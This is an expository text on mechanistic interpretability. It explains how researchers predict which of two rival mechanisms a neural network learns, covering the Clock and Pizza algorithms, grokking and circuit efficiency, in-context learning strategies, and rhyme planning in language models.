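Suppressing a component, or removing the reward for what it does, can show whether training preserves it because of its effect. Predicting which of two mechanisms a network will learn is harder, because researchers have to identify both and find a difference between them that affects training. They have done this in a few small networks, on two kinds of task, modular addition (adding as on a clock face) and learning from examples in the prompt.

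### Addition by rotation

In modular addition, counting starts again from zero at a number called the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so 10 + 5 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm the networks had learned. It turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles and converts the sum into the answer.

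It represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which give a point on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°. So 10 is at 300°, which is the point (0.50, −0.87), and 5 is at 150°, which is (−0.87, 0.50). The network combines the two points with the identities

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

For 10 and 5, these give 0 and 1, the coordinates of the point at 90°, which is where 3 is. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. The answer 3 scores 1, 4 scores 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

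With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be only about 3° apart, and an answer off by one would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart instead of one. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

The evidence for this role claim is unusually good. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed nearly everything from the logits except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so they had removed mostly noise. *Case Study*, an unsigned web page, calls the result the "gold standard" for a complete mechanistic explanation. It also gives the result a passing grade for ruling out alternatives, on the grounds that only an algorithm based on Fourier components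 could explain the Fourier structure of the weights. But another algorithm has the same structure, so this argument doesn't rule it out.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the first algorithm the Clock and described a second, the Pizza. The Pizza starts with the same circles but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 5, the midpoint is (−0.18, −0.18), at an angle of 225°, halfway between 150° and 300°. Doubling 225° gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, so the answer is again 3.

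The Clock algorithm has to multiply numbers that come from different inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm can avoid this multiplication because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and ordinary neurons can easily compute absolute values. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed this doubling of the angle by listing the neuron layer's output for every input, which shows what the layer computes but not how it computes it.

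The Pizza has a weakness. The further apart two numbers are on the circle, the closer their midpoint is to the centre, and the weaker the score for the right answer:

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 = 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 5 = 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 | 0 |

The midpoint of 9 and 3 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 8 and 2, although the two sums have different answers. Zhong and colleagues used the modulus 59, which is odd, so no two numbers were exactly opposite, but some pairs were close to it. Their Pizza network reduced this problem by using several circles. It answered 32.8% of sums correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three.

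This weakness also lets us tell the algorithms apart. In a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network, the right answer's score should depend on how far apart the two numbers are. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula for 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have looked like a good fit.

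Zhong and colleagues then asked what determines which algorithm a network learns. A network with fixed attention, which gives every position the same weight, learned the Pizza, while a standard transformer learned the Clock. They also trained many networks that mixed fixed and learned attention in different proportions. These networks mostly learned the Pizza below a certain share of learned attention and mostly the Clock above it. This threshold was higher in wider networks.

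Zhong and colleagues explain which algorithm a network learns by the resources each algorithm needs. Learned attention makes multiplication easier, which favours the Clock. Widening the network improves its linear layers more than its attention, which favours the Pizza. This explanation is plausible, and at one extreme it is close to a requirement claim, since a network with completely fixed attention can't use attention to multiply. It is less secure between the extremes. Every network in the comparison got all the held-out sums right, so accuracy can't explain the difference, and Zhong and colleagues didn't measure the resources each algorithm needs. They can say which designs lead to which algorithm, which partly answers the training question, but they haven't shown that either algorithm has an advantage.

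A complete description of one Clock network would not have revealed any of this. *Case Study* identifies other architectures as the only weak point in the evidence, and frames the question as whether the algorithm also occurs in larger models. The Pizza shows that even a small change to a one-layer transformer can produce a different algorithm.

Clock and Pizza are not the only possibilities, and the sharp boundary between them describes a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among transformers with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

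Researchers also disagree about how different the two algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined one of the original Pizza networks and argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and of 4 when divided by 5 is 14. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together leave only one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the two designs only as "claimed to learn" Clocks and Pizzas.

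If this is right, "Why the Clock rather than the Pizza?" is still a good question about how a network combines two numbers, but not about its overall strategy, which would be the same in both cases. Anyone who asks why a network uses one mechanism rather than another has to say at what level of detail the two count as different.

### Why networks stop memorising

Nanda and colleagues trained their networks on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing. The networks soon got every training sum right but almost every other sum wrong, so they had memorised the examples. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, they began to get the other sums right as well, a delayed improvement called grokking.

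Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they looked for it in earlier checkpoints. They removed the five frequencies from the logits and measured how much worse the network did on its training sums. At first the removal made little difference. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes it did more and more damage, while accuracy on the held-out sums stayed low. The trigonometric circuit was growing gradually while the network still had its memorised answers. The network lost those answers and started to generalise only after this period.

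Why would training replace a mechanism that already gets every training sum right? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answered by comparing the two mechanisms. Their training loss had two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first part is low when the network gives the right answers a high probability. The second part, weight decay, penalizes large weights. Here $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every answer is right, the first part keeps falling as the logits grow, because larger logits make the network more confident. But larger logits usually require larger weights, which raise the second part.

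Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If a network has a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising circuit, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one. Accuracy on the training sums stays perfect while accuracy on new sums rises.

Their explanation of grokking needs three assumptions: both circuits do well on the training data, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and the generalising circuit takes longer to learn. They tested whether these assumptions suffice in a simulation where each circuit was a fixed table of answers and gradient descent could adjust only how strongly each table counted.

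| Generalising circuit | What happened in the simulation |
|---|---|
| More efficient, slower to learn | It memorised first and generalised later |
| Less efficient, slower to learn | It never generalised |
| More efficient, equally fast to learn | It generalised from the start |

Varma and colleagues built the assumptions into the simulation, so it shows only that those assumptions lead to grokking. They still had to explain why generalising should be more efficient.

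### The critical dataset size

The argument is about what happens when researchers add one more sum to the training data. The trigonometric circuit generalises, so it already gives the right answer and its weights needn't change. The memorising circuit almost certainly gives a wrong answer, so it needs more weight to store the right one. Its efficiency therefore falls as the dataset grows, while the trigonometric circuit's efficiency stays the same.

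Suppose, with invented figures, that to give confident answers the trigonometric circuit needs squared weights totalling 1,000, while the memorising circuit needs 1 per training sum. The memorising circuit then needs the smaller total with 500 training sums, and the trigonometric circuit needs the smaller total with 3,000. Varma and colleagues call the size at which the two totals are equal, here 1,000 training sums, the critical dataset size.

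Stronger weight decay multiplies both mechanisms' penalties by the same number, so the critical size doesn't change. The ranking under the score $J(m)$ could depend on the weight given to the penalty, but here both mechanisms can fit the training data, so the one with the smaller penalty wins at any weight above zero.

Varma and colleagues derived several predictions from this and tested them on addition modulo 113. The first was about how large a network's weights must be to produce logits of a given size. To obtain networks that only memorised, they gave each training sum a random answer, so that there was no rule to learn. For networks that only generalised, they trained on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric pattern. The memorising networks needed larger weights the more sums they had to store, while the generalising networks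 needed weights of the same size for any number of sums. Individual runs varied a lot, and the best memorising networks needed smaller weights than some generalising ones.

The more surprising prediction was that grokking should be reversible. If a network that has learned to add is trained further on a dataset below the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than adding, and the network should return to it. Varma and colleagues called this "ungrokking". They trained networks on every possible sum and then continued with only some of them. When few enough sums remained, accuracy on the others fell from 100% to almost zero. The researchers had only removed examples, without adding any that conflicted with addition. The drop occurred over a narrow range of dataset sizes, which was nearly the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. They also saw ungrokking in nine other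 tasks, though in a few of these the strength of weight decay mattered.

Describing the component's role isn't enough to predict this kind of result. Before the researchers removed any examples, even a complete and correct description of the trigonometric circuit would have given no reason to expect it to disappear. Varma and colleagues could predict its disappearance because they had compared the circuit with a rival.

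Their last prediction was less definite. Near the critical size, the network might settle on either circuit or on a mixture, which would lead to "semi-grokking", a delayed rise to middling accuracy. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums, at least 6 clearly ended this way, one at 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the 6 would have done so too with longer training. Lasting mixtures are therefore much less certain than ungrokking.

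The critical size also depended on a network's starting weights. Networks that had already learned to add fell to about 70% accuracy when 800 to 1,000 sums remained, whereas one that started from random weights reached about 70% with around 2,000. Varma and colleagues concluded that a single critical size is an oversimplification. They also found that on small datasets, networks that started with the trigonometric circuit ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. So training from scratch did not reliably find the solution with the lower loss, and comparing losses was not enough to predict the result exactly.

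### Later tests of circuit efficiency

The theory depends on weight decay, but other researchers have observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues knew this and suggested that gradient descent itself has a similar preference for efficient circuits. That would also explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay weakens, but they didn't test it, and they didn't explain why the trigonometric circuit takes longer to learn than memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits circuit efficiency with successful predictions, and adds that changing the size of the starting weights can cause or prevent grokking. Varma and colleagues regard this as compatible with their theory, because very large starting weights can slow generalisation, and slow generalisation is one of their three assumptions.

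Later studies mostly support the importance of dataset size. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks of 12,000 parameters from many random starting points and found that they generalise only if the training set covers a minimum share of the data, a threshold it identifies with the critical dataset size. But other theories of grokking also imply that small datasets prevent generalisation, so the threshold alone doesn't show that efficiency causes it.

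*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured how long networks took to generalise when learning addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Its formula implies that doubling its measure of data reduces the time to about a quarter, and that doubling the strength of weight decay reduces it to about two thirds. By the time the networks generalised, their weight norm was typically 42% of its value when they had memorised the training data. This fits the idea that a mechanism with a smaller weight norm replaces one with a larger norm.

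The same paper reports that networks never generalise when weight decay is weaker than about 1.0, which would contradict Varma and colleagues' claim that the strength of weight decay affects only how quickly networks generalise. But the paper counts a network as having failed if it hasn't generalised after 150,000 steps, so some of these networks might have generalised with more training.

More data doesn't always help within a fixed amount of training. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) cites experiments on parity, where a network must determine whether the number of ones in part of its input is odd or even. Networks generalised from smaller datasets but failed to learn from a larger one in the time allowed. Anyone who used an account of which mechanism is more efficient in the end to predict what a network does after limited training would have got these cases wrong, although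 the results don't refute the account itself. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) studies whether the speeds of memorising and generalising predict how large a network has to be before grokking begins.

### Two ways to learn from a prompt

In-context learning means using examples in the prompt to do a task, with no change to the weights. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ask why transformers learn one in-context learning strategy rather than another. For each of three kinds of task, they drew a number of specific tasks at random, then trained a transformer only on sequences from those tasks.

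| What the transformer predicts | Memorising strategy | Generalising strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The next ball drawn from an urn | Work out which training urn this is | Count the balls drawn so far |
| The next value of a noisy linear function | Work out which training function this is | Fit a new function to the examples |
| The label of a noisy item | Use the items and labels from training | Use the labels of similar items in the prompt |

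Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 20%. Someone draws 100 balls from an unknown urn, and 60 are red. The memorising strategy treats the urn as one of the two training urns. The 80% urn is much more likely, so the strategy predicts red with a probability of about 80%. The generalising strategy allows for any mixture of colours and predicts red with a probability of about 60%. The memorising strategy is better on the training urns because it starts with more information, but the generalising strategy is usually better on new urns.

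The transformers behaved much like one strategy or the other, depending on the number of training tasks $D$ and the amount of training $N$. With few tasks they memorised, and with many they generalised. At intermediate numbers, they generalised first and later switched to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts and how complex it is. The balance between the two is

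$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \log 2\,\big(K_M^{\,b} - K_G^{\,b}\big)$$

$\Delta L(D)$ is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is than the generalising strategy's on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorising and generalising strategies. The numbers $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $b$ come from fitting the formula to the transformers' behaviour. The predicted output is a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions. The memorising strategy gets the weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, which is more than half when $\eta$ is positive.

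The memorising strategy has to store every training task, so its complexity grows with $D$. Early in training, $N$ is small, the complexity term dominates, and the simpler generalising strategy is ahead. As training continues, the memorising strategy's lower loss counts for more, and it can overtake the generalising strategy. With invented figures again of $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$, a difference in loss of 0.1, and a complexity term of 10, the two strategies are level when $0.1\sqrt{N} = 10$, at $N = 10{,}000$. If additional tasks double the complexity term and leave the rest unchanged, the crossover moves to $N = 40{,}000$.

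The formula fits very well. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted its three numbers on some combinations of $D$ and $N$, then used them to predict the transformers' behaviour on others. In linear regression, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions. In classification, it agreed with them 92% of the time, and in the urn task the rank correlation was 0.97. They repeated this for 72 combinations of task and settings, such as different network widths and prompt lengths. The formula also correctly implied that the switch to memorising would be abrupt, and that the time before the switch would grow faster than the number of tasks. In the last two cases they measured, the switch came later than predicted, which they attribute to reducing the step size during training.

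Testing on new combinations makes it harder to adjust the weight on complexity until the right mechanism wins. It doesn't fully prevent this, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's parameters separately for each width. They found that wider networks memorised more and had a lower fitted value of $b$, and they suggest that larger models penalise complexity less. That may be true, but the formula only allows for this difference and didn't predict it.

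Wurgaft and colleagues did not examine the transformers' weights. They can predict when a transformer will behave as if it were counting balls, but not which heads do the counting or whether the two strategies have separate circuits. Their account is close to a comparative explanation of a behaviour, but explaining why the network uses any particular component would also require a claim about that component's role.

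### Why the order differs

The two comparisons imply that networks memorise before they generalise in modular addition, but generalise first in the urn task and may memorise later.

The two cases differ at the end of training because memorisation improves performance on the training data in only one of them. A network that has memorised its training sums is no more accurate on them than one that can add, so the less complex mechanism wins. A transformer that has memorised the training urns predicts them better than one that only counts, and with enough training this advantage outweighs the added complexity.

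The early stage of training is harder to predict. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that networks initially favour the simpler solution, but networks learn the list of several thousand sums before the trigonometric algorithm, which is presumably simpler. Varma and colleagues take the faster learning of the list as given. So neither account lets us predict which of two mechanisms a network will learn first on a new task. If a network is trained for only a limited time, that may matter more than which mechanism would win eventually.

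### Rivals that share parts

Both accounts treat the rivals as separate mechanisms that compete. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found two rivals that share components. As in their earlier work on induction heads, a two-layer transformer saw two labelled handwritten characters and had to label another example of one of them. This time, each kind of character always had the same label.

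The network could therefore succeed in two ways. It could find the matching character in the sequence and copy the label next to it, as an induction head does. Or it could use the label it learned for the character in training, find that label in the sequence, and copy it. To see which strategy the network used, the researchers swapped the two labels in a test sequence. A network that matches characters then gives the label now next to the character, while one that relies on memory gives the label from training.

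The network first learned to match characters and later switched to remembering labels. The induction heads in the second layer stayed almost the same during the switch, but the heads in the first layer changed. They had attended to the previous item, which allows the second layer to match characters, and they came to attend to their own position instead. When Singh and colleagues put the final version of the second layer into earlier checkpoints, the network's behaviour at each stage barely changed, except at the very start. The second-layer heads copy a label from the sequence under both strategies, so we cannot tell from their role which strategy the network is using.

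The shared layer also helps to explain why the network learned to match characters at all, when it later abandoned that strategy. When the researchers assigned labels at random in every sequence, so that only matching worked and memory was useless, the network learned very slowly. It learned matching quickly when they gave it the second layer from the finished network, which by then relied on memory. In a stricter test, a second layer from a network that had only ever been able to use memory also worked, but only if it came from the middle of that network's training, between about 10 million and 32 million sequences. Later versions of the layer were too specialised.

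The rivals competed as well. Once a network had fully learned to rely on memory, further training on the ordinary sequences did not lead it to match characters. Singh and colleagues borrow the word "coopetition" from game theory for this combination of competition and cooperation. They reproduce it in a small model, which looks like this if we replace its vectors with single numbers:

$$L = \big[(1-abc)^2 + \mu\big]\,(1-dbc)^2 + \kappa\,(ad)^2$$

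The product $abc$ stands for matching and $dbc$ for memory. Both contain $b$ and $c$, the shared second layer, so progress on either strategy helps the other. The last term penalizes keeping both $a$ and $d$, the two possible uses of the first layer. If $\mu$ is positive, a perfect matching circuit still leaves some loss, and only memory can bring it to zero. In the full model, $d$ contains more numbers than $a$, so it takes longer to learn. Matching therefore develops first, then disappears as memory develops.

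The model suggests how to reverse the outcome. If $\mu$ is zero, matching is eventually as good as memory, and since it develops faster, it should last. Singh and colleagues reasoned that matching is at a disadvantage because the two examples of a character are different drawings, which are harder to match. They therefore trained a network on sequences in which the two drawings were identical, and it learned to match characters and kept doing so. The same change had a similar effect in a 12-layer transformer, where matching showed no sign of declining during the training run.

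This strongly supports their explanation, because when they changed the condition that was supposed to give memory its advantage, the other strategy won. Varma and colleagues had earlier suggested that weight decay could preserve in-context learning. They knew of results in which in-context learning lasted with weight decay and faded without it, and proposed that it lasted because it was the more efficient circuit. Both explanations may be right, since weight decay changes how heavily each strategy is penalized, while changing the condition affects how well each one works.

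Shared parts complicate experiments that remove a rival. In the toy network with two paths, path B could perform the whole task when trained without path A, but this transformer learned matching more slowly when memory was made useless. The same transformer learns matching quickly when memory is also useful, so the slower learning doesn't show that matching is a poor strategy for a two-layer transformer. Researchers need to check whether the rival was helping before they use a network without it as a foil.

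### Which cost, and which rivals?

The predictions are only as good as the measure used to compare the mechanisms. Varma and colleagues had good reason to use squared weights, because weight decay was part of the training loss. They point out that gradient descent is also subject to other constraints, such as how much information fits between layers and how much circuits interfere with each other. A theory based on weights alone may fail where these constraints matter more.

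The measure that Wurgaft and colleagues use is further from what happens in training. In theory, a strategy's complexity is the length of the shortest program that carries it out. That length can't be computed, so they compressed the code and data for each strategy and used the size of the smallest file. They assume a simple relation between a strategy's complexity and how hard it is to implement in a transformer, and they call this assumption a crucial limitation. The good fit suggests that file size correlates with something that matters to training, but it doesn't show what that is.

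The rivals in the urn task were also unusually easy to identify, because researchers created the task and can write down both strategies as formulas. In modular addition, researchers understand only one of the two mechanisms. Varma and colleagues could describe the trigonometric circuit precisely, but measured the memorising circuit as whatever was left of the logits after subtracting the trigonometric part. They note that the memorising circuit includes at least two algorithms, one of which treats 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as the same sum.

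All the networks were small, and most had one or two layers. A large language model uses many circuits together to predict a single word, and each may improve the prediction only a little. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and speed of learning to matter there too, but note that efficiency is harder to define when no single circuit gets the training data right. Their explanation of a sudden switch also requires that no circuits fall between the two kinds in efficiency. If a language model could learn many circuits of intermediate efficiency, it might shift gradually from one to the next, and there would be no single rival to compare.

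## How to add a comparison to a circuit explanation

The following procedure adds a comparison with a rival mechanism to an ordinary circuit study. It combines methods that researchers have used separately, mostly in small networks, and is not an established protocol.

1. State the role claim. Say what the component reads, what it writes and on which inputs, and test this with patching as well as ablation.
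2. Name the foil. "Rather than position look-up" and "rather than the backup head" call for different experiments.
3. Obtain the rival mechanism in a working network.
4. Check that it really is a different mechanism.
5. Measure both mechanisms in one currency, chosen before seeing the results.
6. Find the difference between them that accounts for the ranking.
7. Change that condition, and see whether the ranking reverses and whether newly trained networks follow it.

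The third step is usually the hardest. Researchers can train the same design again from other random seeds, which interferes least with training, but every seed may produce the same mechanism. A different architecture is more likely to produce a rival, as when Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights and got the Pizza algorithm, but it may also affect the loss in other ways. Retraining after removing the component takes little compute but often just restores the old mechanism. Penalizing the component during training can suppress more than researchers intended. They can also set the weights by hand, which works even for a mechanism that gradient descent would never find. Researchers can therefore use a hand-built rival to answer the advantage question, but not to show that training might have produced it.

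The comparison can use the loss, including any penalty that was part of training, or the number of training steps needed to reach a given loss. Measuring both is useful because a network can learn one mechanism faster than another without reaching a lower final loss. A good precedent for the last step is the work on ungrokking, in which Varma and colleagues predicted that removing enough training examples would make networks go back to memorising.

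### When are two mechanisms different?

If a network has only rebuilt tagging in another head, researchers still have no alternative mechanism to compare tagging with. Corrupting the tags would distinguish tagging from position look-up, but researchers can choose such a test only if they know what the alternative might be.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a test for whether two networks share a mechanism when nobody knows how either one works. Researchers first make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its mechanism unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network, measuring similarity by how accurately a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. The variant should be closer only about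 half the time if the two networks share a mechanism, and almost every time if they don't.

Each round makes this comparison twice, once starting from each network. If the variant is closer $s$ times in $n$ rounds, the score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Over 100 rounds, there are 200 comparisons. The congruity is 1 if the variant is closer in 100 of them, and 0.1 if it is closer in 190.

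The paper tested this on networks whose algorithms were known because people had programmed them. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list first, and the other two counted. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

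Whether two sorting networks count as the same depends on the foil, as with the Clock and the Pizza. Another sorting network is not a rival if we ask why a network sorts rather than counts, but it may be one if we ask why the network sorts in ascending rather than descending order.

The paper also compared language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier researchers had found one circuit for these sentences in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and the paper offers only a tentative explanation.

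The method requires researchers to have found the circuit already, or they won't know which components they can alter safely. A linear map may also miss a nonlinear similarity. GPT-2 and Pythia had different training data, which could account for some of the difference between their activations. When researchers have a specific rival in mind, corrupting the tags is a more informative test.

### An invented example

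The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers train a small language model five times, for 100,000 steps each, from the same starting weights but with the training texts in a different order. The same head becomes an induction head in every run. The table gives average losses on repeated names, including the penalty on large weights. Losses differ by about 0.01 between runs.

| Condition | Loss | Steps needed to reach a loss of 0.50 |
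|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.40 | 20,000 |
| Head switched off after training | 2.10 | |
| Head switched off, then 2,000 steps of retraining | 0.41 | |
| Trained without the head from the start | 0.40 | 60,000 |
| Trained without a different head from the start | 0.40 | 22,000 |

The claim about the head's role holds. Switching the head off makes the model much worse at handling repeated names but raises the loss on other text by only 0.02. When the researchers patch in the head's output from the text about Marta Lindqvist, the model answers "Lindqvist" 94% of the time.

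The claim that "the network needs this head" is true only if it means that this trained network needs the head while its weights stay fixed. A little retraining repairs the damage from removing the head, and networks trained without it end up performing just as well.

The researchers then corrupt the tags to see what has replaced the head. The retrained networks no longer output the surname, so another head must have taken over the matching, using tags that the first layer was already writing. The networks trained without the head still output "Kowalski", but fail when the researchers alter the position information, so they have learned position look-up. Since the retrained networks still use tagging, only the networks trained without the head allow a comparison between tagging and look-up.

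In that comparison, the final losses are the same, which gives no support to the idea that tagging predicts better or achieves the same predictions with smaller weights. But look-up takes three times as long to learn. Losing a head might slow any network down, so the researchers also trained networks without a different head, and those needed only 2,000 extra steps. Of the candidate explanations, the evidence therefore supports faster learning.

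Learning speed is still only a candidate explanation, because the experiment shows that tagging is quicker to learn but not that this is why the network uses it. To test that, the researchers could keep the head switched off for the first 60,000 steps, until look-up has formed, and then switch it on. If speed is the reason networks use tagging, these networks should keep look-up, because it has already removed most of the error that would have strengthened tagging. If they switch to tagging anyway, tagging probably has another advantage that the losses were too coarse to show.

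The result also depends on when training ends. If the researchers had stopped after 30,000 steps, they would have found a much higher loss in the networks without the head and might have concluded that tagging predicts better.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Published claims about large models rarely come with this much evidence. One well-known claim is that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

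A model could improvise such a line, choosing each word as it comes and taking rhyme into account only at the end. Or it could plan the line, choosing a candidate for the last word before it starts and writing towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation.

To look inside the model, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that they had trained to imitate Haiku's layers of neurons with a dictionary of 30 million features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline, the invisible character that ends the first line. The transcoder imitates Haiku imperfectly, so they tested what they had found by intervening on Haiku itself:

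- They suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline. Haiku then tended to end the line with "habit", and it also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.
- They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, trying this at one position after another. It affected the last word only when they did it at the newline.
- They added "rabbit" or "green" to 25 randomly chosen poems. Haiku ended the line with the added word 70% of the time.

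These results rule out pure improvisation for the couplet about the carrot. If Haiku had chosen the rhyme only at the end of the line, changing features at the newline should not have changed the rhyme. The words before the rhyme also changed, which is even better evidence, because a model could store a rhyme early and still write the rest of the line without using it.

How often Haiku plans is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some, or that Haiku may not always plan. The 70% figure doesn't settle this, because it measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers have inserted, which it might do even in a poem where it would otherwise have improvised. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, and say their method gives satisfying insight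 for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

In the procedure's terms, they have made a role claim and tested it against a rival explanation of the same network, but they haven't compared planning with improvisation as mechanisms. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku switched to the other word it had ready instead of improvising. None of the interventions shows how well Haiku would rhyme without a plan.

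### Why plan and not improvise?

There is already a model that improvises, Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B. When Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave it the same first line in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, it continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

They count a feature as planning for a later word if it points towards that word and if subtracting it early changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and makes the later word disappear. If the feature matters only just before the later word, they call it improvisation. They also have a "can't say" category, which includes cases where the later word was already in the prompt or where subtracting the feature produces nonsense. On the couplet, no feature in Gemma passed the test for planning, and the features for "habit" mattered only at the end of the line.

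Improvisation can therefore produce a reasonable couplet. But Gemma-2-2B differs from Haiku in size, training data and other ways, so comparing their poems wouldn't show what planning contributes. It would be better to compare cases within one model, as Nainani and colleagues did with programming tasks. In one task, Gemma wrote a comma because it was going to sort a list by the second item of each entry. When they suppressed the feature for the later code, Gemma closed the bracket instead. On other, similar tasks, it improvised. They don't explain why Gemma planned in one task but not the others, but finding out would answer the run question for Gemma.

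Researchers disagree about how common planning is in models of this size. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference in activations between lines that end in one rhyme and lines that end in another, and added it to the activations at the end of a couplet's first line. This shifted the rhyme in the second line, though less reliably in the models that were worst at rhyming. They also deleted the first line and the final word of the second, and had the models fill in that word again. The models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that they had written the line to lead up to it. Maar and colleagues conclude that such planning is universal.

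Hanna and Ameisen (2026) are more sceptical in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They too could change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line, in Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. But the words the models then wrote before the new rhyme made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models prepare a rhyme in advance but seldom shape the line to fit it.

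*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated Anthropic's newline experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In one setup with Gemma 2 2B, adding a rhyme word's feature at the newline made that word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't change the rhyme. Jacopin also replaced all of Gemma's activations at the newline with those from an almost identical poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The activations at the newline differed between the two poems, so they contained information about the rhyme, but Gemma didn't use that information when choosing the rhyme.

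Some of this disagreement comes from where the interventions were made. Maar and colleagues redirected the rhyme in every model by intervening on the last word of the first line, but intervening on the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Jacopin's newline experiments would not detect a rhyme that the model takes directly from the last word. The disagreement about whether small models shape the line to fit the rhyme is harder to resolve, because the two groups tested this differently.

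Hanna and Ameisen offer a hypothesis about why larger models plan more. They suggest that planning is hard to implement, since a model has to learn how to prepare for a word separately in each kind of context, and that models learn it only after using up simpler ways of lowering the loss. The usual method of training may also reduce the pressure to plan. During training, a model predicts each word of an existing text, so if it predicts a bad word halfway through a line, the correct word replaces it before the next prediction, and the model never has to finish a line containing its own mistake. This comparative explanation includes a named alternative to planning, a disadvantage of planning, and a reason why training would favor the simpler option first, but nobody has tested it on rhymes.

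To test it, researchers would need a model that improvises but is otherwise like the one that plans. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show how one might train such a model. In ordinary training, the loss on a later word also adjusts what the model computes at earlier positions. They removed that part of the gradient, so that training strengthened a computation only if it helped with the next prediction. They call these models "myopic". The difference in loss between a myopic and an ordinary model measures how much preparing ahead improves the model's predictions.

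On an artificial task designed to require preparation, the ordinary model reached a loss of 0.016 and the myopic one 0.97, not much better than the 1.26 from always outputting zero. The difference was much smaller in language models the size of GPT-2, but it grew with scale and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning increases with model size, though the comparison covers all kinds of preparation, not rhymes in particular.

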